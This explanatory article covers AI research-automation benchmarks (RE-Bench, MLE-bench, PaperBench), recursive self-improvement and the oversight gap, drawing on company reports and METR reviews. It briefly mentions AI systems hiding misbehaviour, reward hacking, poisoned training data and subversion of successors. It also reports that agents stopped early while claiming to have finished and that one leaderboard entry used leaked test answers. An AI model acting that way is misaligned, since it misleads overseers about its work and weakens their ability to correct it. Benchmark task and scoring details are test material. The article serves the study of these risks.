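# AI research-automation evaluations as danger indicators and as development targets

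## What research-automation evaluations measure and why they were built

AI research-automation evaluations test whether AI systems can do the work of the researchers and engineers who develop AI systems. In a typical evaluation, a language model works as an agent, running code and using tools over many steps, and tries to train a small model, speed up a program or reproduce a published result. Researchers call the use of AI for such work "AI R&D automation". Developers run these tests on new models and often publish the scores in a system card, a report released with the model that covers its abilities, risks and safeguards.

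The people who built the first of these tests wanted early warning of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop better successors, which in turn develop better ones. But the leading companies also want AI that can do AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) opens its introduction with the sentence "Frontier AI companies aim to automate AI R&D", and OpenAI has set dates for doing so. A high score can therefore serve both as a danger indicator, a sign that a dangerous ability is near or present, and as a development target, something a developer deliberately works to reach.

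### From Good's argument to company safety policies

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, made this argument in 1965, long before the tests existed. He reasoned that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He did not mean this purely as a warning. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His forecast that someone would more likely than not build one within the twentieth century appears in organism.earth's collection of his sayings. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it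 under control. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* quotes this condition, but many retellings omit it.

I. J. Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", but this step is weak because a machine that can improve on its own design may still gain less from each round than from the one before. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the question as one about returns, meaning how much further improvement a given improvement produces. He illustrated this with k, a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

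With k below 1, self-improvement peters out. If returns grow only with the logarithm of effort, an AI that invests work w gains log(w), and reinvesting that gain brings it to log(w + log(w)), which is barely more. With k slightly above 1, the result resembles the world economy, where people have reinvested their discoveries for centuries and growth has stayed roughly exponential. One reason to expect a k far above 1 is that people could never reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could do the equivalent at once. Yudkowsky defended a version of this view, though he cautioned that the uranium example was an illustration, not an argument by analogy.

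Nobody has settled the value of k for AI research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen et al., 2026), a survey of the technical work, points out that a system must get better at producing the next improvement to count as recursive, and that running an optimisation loop many times is not enough. The survey finds examples of this in limited settings, but no proof of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Anthropic uses a stricter definition, a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* states that "we are not there yet".

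In their safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each name capability thresholds for AI research, which are levels of ability that require further safeguards or reviews. The reason, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is that under some economic models automated research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. The tests were built to tell when a model has reached a threshold.

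### Why automated research counts as a danger

The more familiar worry is that automated researchers would speed up AI progress, since copies could work in parallel, day and night, for as long as there were chips to run them on. Faster progress would bring forward the benefits of AI as well as its weapons uses, so speed alone doesn't determine whether the change is bad. Chan and colleagues focus on whether some things would speed up more than others. Safety is harder to measure than capability, particularly if a model hides its misbehaviour, so automated researchers may advance it more slowly. Legislatures, regulators and workers who need retraining already take years to respond to a new technology, and they may not speed up at all. However, shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into organisations could limit the acceleration.

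The other worry is that automation can widen what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. The need grows because agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour than people can review, and each decision matters more when each new model is a bigger advance. Meanwhile, the company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code needed to spot errors. The gap could also narrow. Agents leave detailed logs that other AI systems can read, and they can be monitored constantly without the objections human staff might raise. People would also have more time for review, though their employers might have them use it to build the next model faster.

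Oversight is especially important when the research produces another AI. A model that writes training code, generates training data or grades a successor's answers affects what the successor learns, and its mistakes can remain after it has been replaced. Chan and colleagues list poisoned training data and reward hacking, in which a model obtains a high score without doing the intended task, among the reasons AI-made research may need more checking than human research. They propose that companies count incidents of subversion by AI systems. Scientific American reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had said recursive self-improvement could raise the risk of people losing control of the technology. This danger can arise before research is fully automated. A model that can do only a fifth of the research can already shape its successor if that fifth includes the training data.

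### The work of AI research and how much of it a test can score

Measuring how much of AI research AI can do requires a list of the tasks involved. Economists who track automation use O\*NET, a US government database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks, but its entries are far too broad for this purpose. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, proposes a finer list of more than sixty tasks. It sorts them into six categories, which Envisioning, a technology reference site, gives as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch AI also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. A rating of 2 means that a person mostly leads and AI assists, while a 4 means that AI leads and a person supervises. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective.

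A computer can score some of this work much more easily than the rest. Decisions such as which experiment to run next or whether to scale up a promising training method usually have no answer key, because nobody runs all the experiments that were not chosen. Pairs of ideas that researchers have already tried are a partial exception, because they know which did better. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted the better idea in such pairs, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Experiment designs are also hard to score automatically, because experts must judge whether a comparison would answer the question.

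Automatic scoring works best for building tasks. A test can measure whether code passes its checks, whether a program runs faster, and whether a trained model makes fewer errors on data it has not seen. Automatic scoring suits only some running tasks. A test can include a small training run and score the outcome, but Epoch AI's list also includes watching large runs for trouble and keeping big clusters of hardware healthy, and a test-builder cannot cheaply stage a failure across a whole data centre.

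Analysis can be scored automatically when the right answer already exists. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguished between models. Interpreting an unexpected result can't be scored this way, because no paper contains the answer in advance. Communication, such as a memo on the main findings, needs a human reader or another model as judge. It may also matter less than it seems, since AI researchers might have other ways of informing each other and never need the memo, as Epoch AI notes.

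Automatic tests mostly cover building, with some coverage of running experiments and analysing results. Epoch AI uses the term "streetlighting" for the mistake of extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure, and notes that fine-tuning a small model is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) raises the same objection to the expectation that recursive self-improvement is close. It describes a trial in which agents were given the research questions of unpublished papers and handled the engineering, but did not start over when an approach had plainly failed.

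This is a serious limit, but the engineering tests are still relevant. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2024), researchers also thought engineering was easier to automate than idea generation. Yet most of them predicted that AI systems able to solve the existing engineering tests would significantly speed up AI R&D.

### Four kinds of measurement

Task tests are the oldest and most controlled kind of evidence. Testers can give the same task to several models, and to skilled people under stated conditions for a human baseline. Developers can also run the tests before putting a model to work, which makes them the best candidates for advance warning. A good score shows that the model can do that task in that setting, but not that a laboratory using many such models would do research faster, since real projects involve unclear goals, old code and colleagues.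 A poor score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out.

Usage data record what happens inside companies. The simplest figure is the share of code that AI writes, which Chan and colleagues put at 50% of new code at Google. Others are the money spent on running agents, the hours researchers spend on each activity, and the list of actions that AI systems may take without permission. These figures show adoption, which a test cannot, but they don't show whether the work was worth doing. A company can generate twice as much code without learning anything more about how to train a model, and the number of lines doesn't show who chose the experiment.

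Staff surveys ask researchers how much more they get done with AI, a gain known as uplift. They are cheap and cover parts of the job that nobody has turned into a test. They are also unreliable, as shown by a randomised trial described in METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025). Experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, using AI tools for some tasks and not for others. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools, yet the developers believed that AI was making them faster. Today's tools are much stronger than the early 2025 ones used in the trial, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to AI's current effect, but the finding that developers misjudged their own speed remains relevant. When METR (2026) reviewed the AI R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing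 this problem along with the sample size and the framing of the questions.

Measuring acceleration directly shows whether models are improving faster than they used to. METR attempted this at Anthropic in a report of November 5, 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the central estimate that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had climbed an index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This kind of measurement comes closest to what people fear, but it can detect acceleration only after it has begun, and it does not by itself identify the cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible and credited AI with roughly 80% of the acceleration, a share it called very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's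 further cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

The same investigation turned up informal polls in which Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were honest and accurate, the company as a whole could have accelerated much less.

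### Amdahl's law

The reason is a piece of arithmetic from computer engineering, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Suppose that a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the accelerated part now takes p/s and the remainder still takes 1 − p. The overall gain is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

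If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the total time falls to 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original, an overall speedup of about 3.6 (1/0.28). The fifth of the work that AI doesn't do now takes up most of that time. Making AI a hundred times faster at its share would raise the overall speedup only to 4.8, and no AI speed could raise it above 5. Extending AI's share from 80% to 95% at the original tenfold speed would raise it to 6.9. At this stage, the share of the work AI can do matters more than its speed, so it is a real loss that the tests measure so little of deciding and designing.

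A common misreading of usage data is to treat the share of code that AI writes as the formula's p. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code (an invented figure), and an AI takes over 80% of that work at ten times the speed. Then p is 0.32, not 0.8, and the overall speed-up is 1.4.

Anthropic has seen this effect in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude, the company's model, produced more code, human review became the constraint. This should worry anyone who accepts the threat model above, because the remaining bottleneck is oversight, and a company in a hurry has an incentive to rush or reduce it.

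Amdahl's law simplifies by assuming a fixed list of tasks, though automation may make some tasks unnecessary and add others. It also describes a single moment, whereas under recursive self-improvement p and s would rise from one generation of models to the next. Whether they would rise fast enough to sustain the process is Yudkowsky's question about k again. Things would also begin to change before full automation. One of METR's objections to Anthropic's February risk report was that its argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before that point.

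### An alarm and a success

When a new model completes a research task that last year's model failed, the staff who maintain the company's safety policy are right to see a step towards a threshold, and perhaps a reason for tighter controls. The same result is also the progress that colleagues who sell coding agents, or who want the next model finished sooner, have been working for.

The two uses also overlap technically, because the automatic scoring that makes a test cheap and repeatable is also what a developer needs to train a model by trial and reward. Salvaggio attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to this kind of training, on problems whose answers a computer can check. Training on tasks like those in a danger test will raise a model's score, but it then becomes hard to tell how much the model's wider ability has improved. This is a version of Goodhart's law,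 the principle that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it.

Measurements meant to warn about AI research automation can also help developers speed it up, even if nobody trains on them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions on commercial grounds and also on safety grounds, arguing that an account of exactly what was driving the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

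## RE-Bench: AI agents and human experts on the same research tasks

METR built RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) in 2024 to find out how close AI agents had come to doing the work of expert AI researchers. Several AI developers and governments had identified a need for such tests. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *RE-Bench* that few existed and that no highly realistic one compared AI directly with people. METR therefore gave human experts and AI agents the same tasks under equivalent conditions.

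The reasoning was that if agents do much worse than experts who have the same resources, they probably can't replace those experts. A high score removes that reassurance but doesn't show that an agent can do the whole job. In a summary for lay readers, Wijk and colleagues describe the aim as measuring how well AI can do "specific parts" of the research that improves AI.

### The seven environments

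METR calls each task an environment. The person or agent receives a starting solution, a way to score progress, and a machine with one to six H100s, Nvidia chips used to train AI models.

Two of the environments are about speed. In Optimize LLM Foundry, the task is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further on new data). In Optimize a Kernel, the task is to write a faster kernel, a small program that runs on the chip itself.

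In Fix Embedding, METR gives the agent a language model with a deliberately damaged embedding layer, the part that turns pieces of text into lists of numbers. The agent must restore the model's performance, using a smaller, intact model as a guide. In Restricted Architecture, the agent builds a model that fills in missing words, using only a short list of basic operations from PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. Scaling Law Experiment is about the formulas researchers use to predict how a model's performance changes with its size and the amount of training.

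In one of the remaining two, the agent fine-tunes GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to answer questions. In the other, it writes a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it act as an agent, for programming-contest problems in the language Rust.

In Optimize LLM Foundry, for example, the agent starts with a script and a configuration file that together run the fine-tuning job on four H100s. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) lists the main causes of delay as the way the script loads data, the number of examples it processes at once, the numerical precision it uses, and some unnecessary data preparation. The agent changes these settings, reruns the script and checks the time.

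An agent could make the script very fast by having it do less training. The scoring program therefore compares the finished model's weights (the numbers learned in training) with those the original script produces. It adds up the absolute differences (the L1 norm) and rejects the solution if the total is too large.

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite ran into this limit. The model tried to process more examples at once, which is faster but changes the learning because a model adjusts its weights after each batch. The scoring program returned no valid score. Nova 2.0 Lite eventually found a valid solution by trial and error, but a researcher who understood the effect of batch size would have needed fewer attempts.

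### Turning a result into a score

One environment produces a time in seconds and another a prediction error, so METR converts the results to a common scale. The starting solution scores 0 and METR's own strong solution, called the reference solution, scores 1:

normalised score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card for that system, reports that the original script took 300 seconds and the reference solution took 94, a saving of 206 seconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the time to 47 seconds, a saving of 253. If scores were calculated directly from runtimes in seconds, its normalised score would be 253/206, or about 1.23, and a script that took 197 seconds would score 0.5.

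The score depends on the choice of scale, however. Halving a runtime from 94 to 47 seconds may be harder than cutting it from 300 to 253, although both save 47 seconds. On a logarithmic scale, where every halving counts the same, Gemini's result would be about 1.60. A score above 1 means that the solution beat the reference. Google described the result as double the human baseline, which is true of the speed, since the solution ran in half the time, but not of the score on either scale.

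### Results at 2, 8 and 32 hours

METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. Wijk and colleagues report that 82% of the attempts scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. Experts could therefore make progress on the tasks in a working day, but most attempts fell short of the reference.

The AI agents used OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with two scaffolds. With a total of two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts scored slightly higher than the best agent with eight hours, and twice as high with 32 hours.

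The 32 hours are the total time across several shorter, independent attempts. METR counted only the best attempt, a method called best-of-k. For people, 32 hours meant four eight-hour attempts by different experts. An agent's 32 hours could be divided in other ways, such as sixteen two-hour runs.

The effect of taking the best attempt can be large. If each attempt has a probability p of reaching the reference solution, the probability that at least one of k attempts reaches it is

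1 − (1 − p)^k

If all environments were equally hard, the experts' 24% success rate would mean that the best of four attempts reaches the reference about 67% of the time. A hypothetical agent that succeeds in one run out of ten would reach it at least once in sixteen runs about 81% of the time.

This suits agents because their results vary so much. Wijk and colleagues found that most agent solutions scored close to zero, but agents submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as people and occasionally found a very good one. On the kernel task, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a solution that beat those of all nine human experts who tried it. These successes would barely show in an average over all the runs.

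The experts probably scored poorly at two hours because they had to read someone else's code and wait for their first experiments before they could improve anything, while an agent could read the code in moments and begin testing. The fourfold lead may also exaggerate the gap, because the starting code scores zero on this scale, and the ratio between two scores can be large when the lower one is close to zero. With more time, people made better use of what they had learned. The 2024 agents gained less from extra hours, whether they used them for one long run or many short ones.

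Best-of-k also requires a way to tell which attempt is best. In most of these environments the agent can check its score as it works, so picking the best attempt is easy, whereas a laboratory with sixteen research results might need weeks to find out which is right. Scaling Law Experiment is an exception, because the agent can't see its score. For that task, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses the average of the attempts instead of the maximum. For the other tasks, Google runs a model 24 times, repeatedly draws random samples of sixteen runs, and takes the best score in each sample. This gives a range of likely results and keeps the estimate from depending on one lucky set of sixteen.

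The comparison at equal hours also leaves out cost. METR noted that running an agent was much cheaper than paying an expert, so a company could afford far more agent attempts for the same money. At equal cost, the experts' lead at 32 hours would shrink, though by how much depends on whether further attempts would still find better solutions.

### Amazon's use of RE-Bench as a risk test

Amazon tests new models against a threshold for automated AI research, which a system crosses when it can "replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development, and deployment" of models that pose severe risks. A model could speed up research a great deal without reaching this threshold. Amazon ran RE-Bench on Nova Premier in 2025 and on Nova 2.0 Lite for its January 2026 report, and concluded both times that the model was below the threshold.

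The failures were quite basic. On Fix Embedding, Nova Premier worked out the damaged model's size from a series of error messages and rebuilt the model, but submitted a file the scoring program could not use. On the same task, Nova 2.0 Lite tried to copy weights between two models of different dimensions. On Restricted Architecture, Nova 2.0 Lite designed one model after another, adding layers and connections, but did not train any of them.

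Amazon's accounts of Nova Premier are fairly generous. Krishna and colleagues praised its systematic debugging on Restricted Architecture and reported that its solution passed through the scoring program. METR read the full transcripts of six tasks and rescored the submissions by hand after removing errors caused by the scaffold. It found that every solution either didn't work or was materially worse than the reference. Amazon's two reports also describe Restricted Architecture differently. In the 2025 report the agent must adapt an already trained model, while in the 2026 report it must design and train its own. A reader with only Amazon's description would have had trouble judging how well the model did.

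METR agreed with Amazon that neither model had crossed the threshold. For Nova 2.0 Lite, METR relied mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon had supplied, so its review was an outside check on Amazon's interpretation, not a separate test of the model. According to METR's statement, which Krishna and colleagues reproduce, Amazon also provided information to help rule out severe under-elicitation, in which testers fail to draw out most of what a model can do. Amazon also told METR enough to put a limit on how long the company had used the model internally before release. This matters because a company can use a model for research as soon as it has trained it, and a test shortly before release would come too late to warn about that use.

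Google also uses RE-Bench to check its models against research thresholds, reasoning that a model that does badly on such a narrow set of tasks is unlikely to speed up AI progress much.

### Intology's claim to have beaten the experts

A small company selling research automation can also advertise a high RE-Bench score as an achievement. Intology (2025) announced its Locus system on November 19 as "the first AI system to outperform human experts at AI R&D". The company wrote that Locus worked autonomously for several days and got superhuman results on RE-Bench "given the same resources as humans", and it ended the announcement by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

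Taken literally, the claim to be first is wrong, because METR's agents had beaten the experts by a wide margin a year earlier when both had two hours. Intology presumably meant that Locus won at the longer time budgets, where people had been ahead. That would have been a real advance, since the main weakness METR had found in AI agents was that they improved their results slowly during long tasks.

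But the human baseline in such a comparison is weaker than it sounds. Intology described the tasks as work that typically takes human experts several days, but METR's experts had eight hours for each attempt. To get a human score for a longer period, METR took the best of several attempts by different people, who each started from the beginning. A system that runs for days can build on what it learned on the first day, but no person in METR's data had that chance. Beating the best of four eight-hour attempts therefore doesn't show that Locus would beat one expert who spent four working days on the problem.

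"The same resources" is ambiguous for the same reason. It could mean the same number of hours or the same chips, and in neither case would running the model necessarily cost the same as paying an expert. Intology's announcement thread gave no scores for individual environments, so readers could not tell whether Locus won in all of them or owed its average to one or two. A very large speed-up on the kernel task could offset weak results elsewhere. Sceptics also pointed out that the results were self-reported, that Intology had published no paper on the system, and that it had not disclosed the underlying model. The claim may be true, but it is much weaker evidence than a result whose transcripts outsiders can read.

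### Scores in 2026

Whatever Locus achieved, ordinary models were not far behind. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives success rates from run logs that METR released for its work on time horizons. Time horizons measure the length of tasks AI can complete, and METR's work on them draws partly on RE-Bench. Each run counts as either a success or a failure. By this measure, o1-preview succeeded in about 1% of runs and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 8% and 9%, which fits METR's finding that most early agent solutions were poor. GPT-5 reached 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%.

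The page doesn't explain what score counts as a success, so 97% isn't necessarily the share of runs that beat a human expert. Newer models also don't always do better. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, has a success rate of 25%, lower than the older GPT-5's. Still, one model passes almost every time, so RE-Bench is saturated on this measure.

The continuous scores have no such ceiling, since an agent can always try to make a script a few seconds faster. Google DeepMind reported an average of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. RE-Bench can therefore still rank models, but the ranking is now less relevant to METR's question. Once models regularly beat the reference solutions, RE-Bench can't be used to argue that they are too weak to do an expert's work. Google still placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold, so that threshold must be higher than the reference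 solution's score.

The two sets of figures also show how much the method of counting matters. Google's average of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro is slightly better than the reference solutions, yet the model succeeded in only 35% of its runs in METR's logs. Google used sixteen attempts per task and, in most cases, kept the best. It also left out the two environments that need internet access, so its average covers five tasks instead of seven. The scaffolds may have differed too. These differences don't make either figure wrong, but RE-Bench scores from two companies could easily come from different tests.

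### What the tasks leave out, and who can train on them

METR expected high scores to exaggerate what agents could do in a laboratory. Wijk and colleagues point out that the environments are smaller than real research engineering, with clearer goals and quicker feedback. An agent that breaks the fine-tuning script finds out within minutes, whereas a researcher who makes a poor decision about a large training run may not find out until weeks later, when the computing time has been used up.

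The tasks also leave very little choice of problem. Someone at METR had already decided that the script was worth speeding up, written a strong solution to show that it was possible, and chosen the measure of success. The human baseline is also limited, because the experts worked on unfamiliar code for a single day. Researchers at an AI company may have known their code for years, and an agent that beats a newcomer might not beat them.

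METR also cautioned that its 2024 results may have understated what agents could do for a developer willing to spend more on them, since running a model costs so little compared with expert labour. Better scaffolds and more attempts can raise a score without changing the model, which is one reason to treat an old, low result as out of date.

METR published the environments and the agents' transcripts so that other researchers could use and check them, but this also makes it easier to optimize for the benchmark. Because each environment scores solutions automatically, a developer could use it for reinforcement learning, training a model by trial and reward. METR can ask people not to train on the files, but it has to rely on their good faith once they have downloaded them. With only seven tasks, engineers could also tune a scaffold to each one, and a model could learn good solutions from the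 published transcripts even if its developer didn't intend to train on them.

The scores don't prove that this has happened. The rise from 62% to 97% between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 could come from a general improvement in engineering ability, from training on similar tasks, or from exposure to RE-Bench itself. Testers could distinguish these explanations by giving both models new environments of similar difficulty that no developer had seen. If Opus 4.6 kept most of its lead there, the improvement would reflect general skill and be much more relevant to a company's real research.

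## MLE-bench and PaperBench: risk tests that became public leaderboards

OpenAI published two research-automation tests, MLE-bench in October 2024 and PaperBench in April 2025. It presented both as ways to track risk and publicly released the tasks and scoring code. Companies and universities soon began competing on MLE-bench, and by 2026 several groups were training models on tasks like the ones in it. The worry with RE-Bench was that developers might train on the test and spoil it. OpenAI's two tests raise a further worry, that publishing such tests speeds up the automation they are supposed to track.

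### Kaggle medals as a score

MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. In one, the task is to predict how mRNA vaccine molecules degrade. OpenAI screened 586 competitions by hand and kept those that resembled modern machine-learning work and that it could grade fairly (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024). It rated 22 of the 75 as low in complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding model training time. These 22 make up MLE-bench Lite, a cheaper version of the test.

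The agent gets the description and the data, and has 24 hours on a machine with one Nvidia A10 chip. It must write a program that trains a model, then submit the model's predictions in a file. The agent can use a tool to check whether the file is valid, but cannot see how well it scores. OpenAI forbids agents from filling in answers from memory or looking up solutions online. It uses GPT-4o to search the agents' logs for violations, and a plagiarism detector to compare their code with public solutions.

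A grading program then ranks the predictions against the human competitors' results and awards a medal by Kaggle's rules. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, bronze requires a top 10% finish and silver a top 5% finish. With fewer than 100 teams, a top 40% finish earns bronze. The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. A perfect score would be exceptional for a person, since OpenAI counted only nine people who had ever won medals in 75 different competitions.

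OpenAI proposed MLE-bench as a measure of model autonomy under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and suggested similar uses under Anthropic's and Google's policies. Chan and colleagues shared the worry that automated research could outpace efforts to secure and control the resulting models. They believed a model that solved a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably do many open-ended machine-learning tasks. But they also called the prospect exciting and listed benefits such as faster medical and safety research.

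Kaggle medals are doubtful evidence that a system can do open-ended research. Like RE-Bench's tasks, Kaggle competitions have clear goals and fixed measures of success. Their data are also tidy, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge these features as a limitation. *FML-bench* (2025), a rival test, adds that MLE-bench's emphasis on managing data and formatting submissions may draw attention away from understanding machine learning. OpenAI itself asked for more tests that resemble the work of training large language models, and later ones such as PostTrainBench attempt to do so. As with RE-Bench, a low score was still informative.

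### First results in 2024

The best agent combined OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions, and won medals in 16.9% of attempts. GPT-4o reached 8.7% with AIDE but only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds, so the choice of scaffold could change the result tenfold. Some of the agents with general-purpose scaffolds stopped within minutes, although they had been told to use the full 24 hours.

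With one attempt per competition, o1-preview won a medal 16.9% of the time. With eight attempts, it won at least one medal 34.1% of the time, but that figure would have been about 77% if every competition were equally hard. The agent tended to win in the same competitions repeatedly, and in most of the others it won nothing in eight attempts.

Extra hardware made no clear difference either. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of attempts without any graphics chip, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and these differences are within the margin of error. In the logs that OpenAI inspected, the agent never tried to use the second chip.

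Because the competitions and many winning solutions are public, Chan and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o was relying on memory. They rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise, and its medal rate only fell from 8.5% to 8.4%. They also found no link between how familiar the model was with a competition's web pages and how well it did. This is good evidence that GPT-4o wasn't relying on memory, but it doesn't cover later models, whose training data could include MLE-bench itself.

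*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, won medals in 37.9% of attempts on MLE-bench Lite. In 2024, o1-preview with AIDE had reached 35.9% on the same 22 competitions. The comparison is rough because the scaffolds and chips differed, but a small open model now does about as well as the best agent of 2024.

### PaperBench and its grading tree

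PaperBench's tasks are closer to research. The agent receives one of 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and must write code from scratch that reproduces its experiments. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) estimate in *PaperBench* that this takes a human expert at least several days. The agent may browse the web but may not use the original code. OpenAI found ten violations in 646 runs and gave each a score of zero.

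This ban separates PaperBench from CORE-Bench, which gives the agent the original code. CORE-Bench is saturated, which means that agents have become good at installing and running other people's research code. That saves researchers time, but it is a much smaller part of the job than building the experiments from a written description, so CORE-Bench's saturation is weak evidence of how close PaperBench is to saturation.

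A replication can succeed in part, so OpenAI breaks each paper's contributions into a tree of smaller and smaller requirements, ending in leaves that are each graded pass or fail. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total. Some require that the agent wrote the right code, others that the code ran, and others that the results match the paper's. The agent doesn't see the tree, which OpenAI developed over several weeks with one of the paper's authors.

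Each leaf scores 0 or 1, and each branch gets the weighted average of the parts below it:

branch score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

As an invented example, suppose one experiment has three leaves: writing the code (weight 1), running it (weight 1) and matching the results (weight 2). An agent that writes correct code but never runs it scores 25% for that experiment. If the experiment carries 60% of the paper's weight and the agent earns no other credit, its replication score is 15%. A score of 15% or 20% can therefore mean that the agent wrote a lot of code but reproduced no results.

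OpenAI runs the agent's finished code on a fresh machine so that the agent can't simply type in the published numbers. Grading one replication by hand took tens of hours, so OpenAI uses a language model as the judge. To check the judge, Starace and colleagues compared its grades with their own hand grades for five partial replications. The judge they chose, o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. F1 combines how often the judge's verdicts are right with how many of the correct cases it finds. The larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper, compared with $66 for o3-mini.

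### PaperBench agents against doctoral researchers

In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, o1 scored 13.2%, and the other models scored under 10%. Most of the models stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. When OpenAI removed the option to stop and told the agents to work piece by piece, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 16.1%, reversing their ranking.

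For comparison, OpenAI recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in machine learning. Three people tried each paper part-time, and after a week OpenAI extended only the best attempt on each paper. On three papers, these attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1. The agent was ahead at first, but it gained little after its first hour and fell behind the people after about a day, a pattern METR had also seen in RE-Bench.

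The comparison somewhat favours the people, because their score is the best of three attempts while o1's is an average of three runs. They could also use ChatGPT and coding assistants, so the baseline reflects researchers working with early-2025 AI. Even so, they scored far below 100%, which suggests that satisfying the whole tree takes more work than a skilled outsider can do in a working week.

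Other researchers have used PaperBench to evaluate their own systems. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tests a method for replicating papers on part of PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that checks whether the code looks right without running it. For o1, Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.48, between scores on Code-Dev and full PaperBench. A team that optimises for Code-Dev may produce an agent that writes plausible code whose experiments fail.

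### Competition on the MLE-bench leaderboard

OpenAI's code repository for the benchmark, *mle bench*, includes a public leaderboard that gained 20 entries between May 2025 and February 2026. Some of these entries appear below, with the best result of 2024 for comparison.

| Date | Agent | Language model | Medals, all 75 competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 17.1% |
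| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 31.6% |
| October 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6% |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 61.3% |
| February 2026 | Disarray (uses leaked test answers) | four models together | 77.8% |

Better language models explain only part of the rise. Famou-Agent gained 16 points in eleven weeks while its listed model stayed the same, so the gain presumably came from the scaffold. Many of these scaffolds run a search, in which the agent writes several solutions, tests them, and builds on the best. This is a sensible way to win a Kaggle competition, but it is less useful when testing one idea takes a month of computing time or when nobody has decided what to measure.

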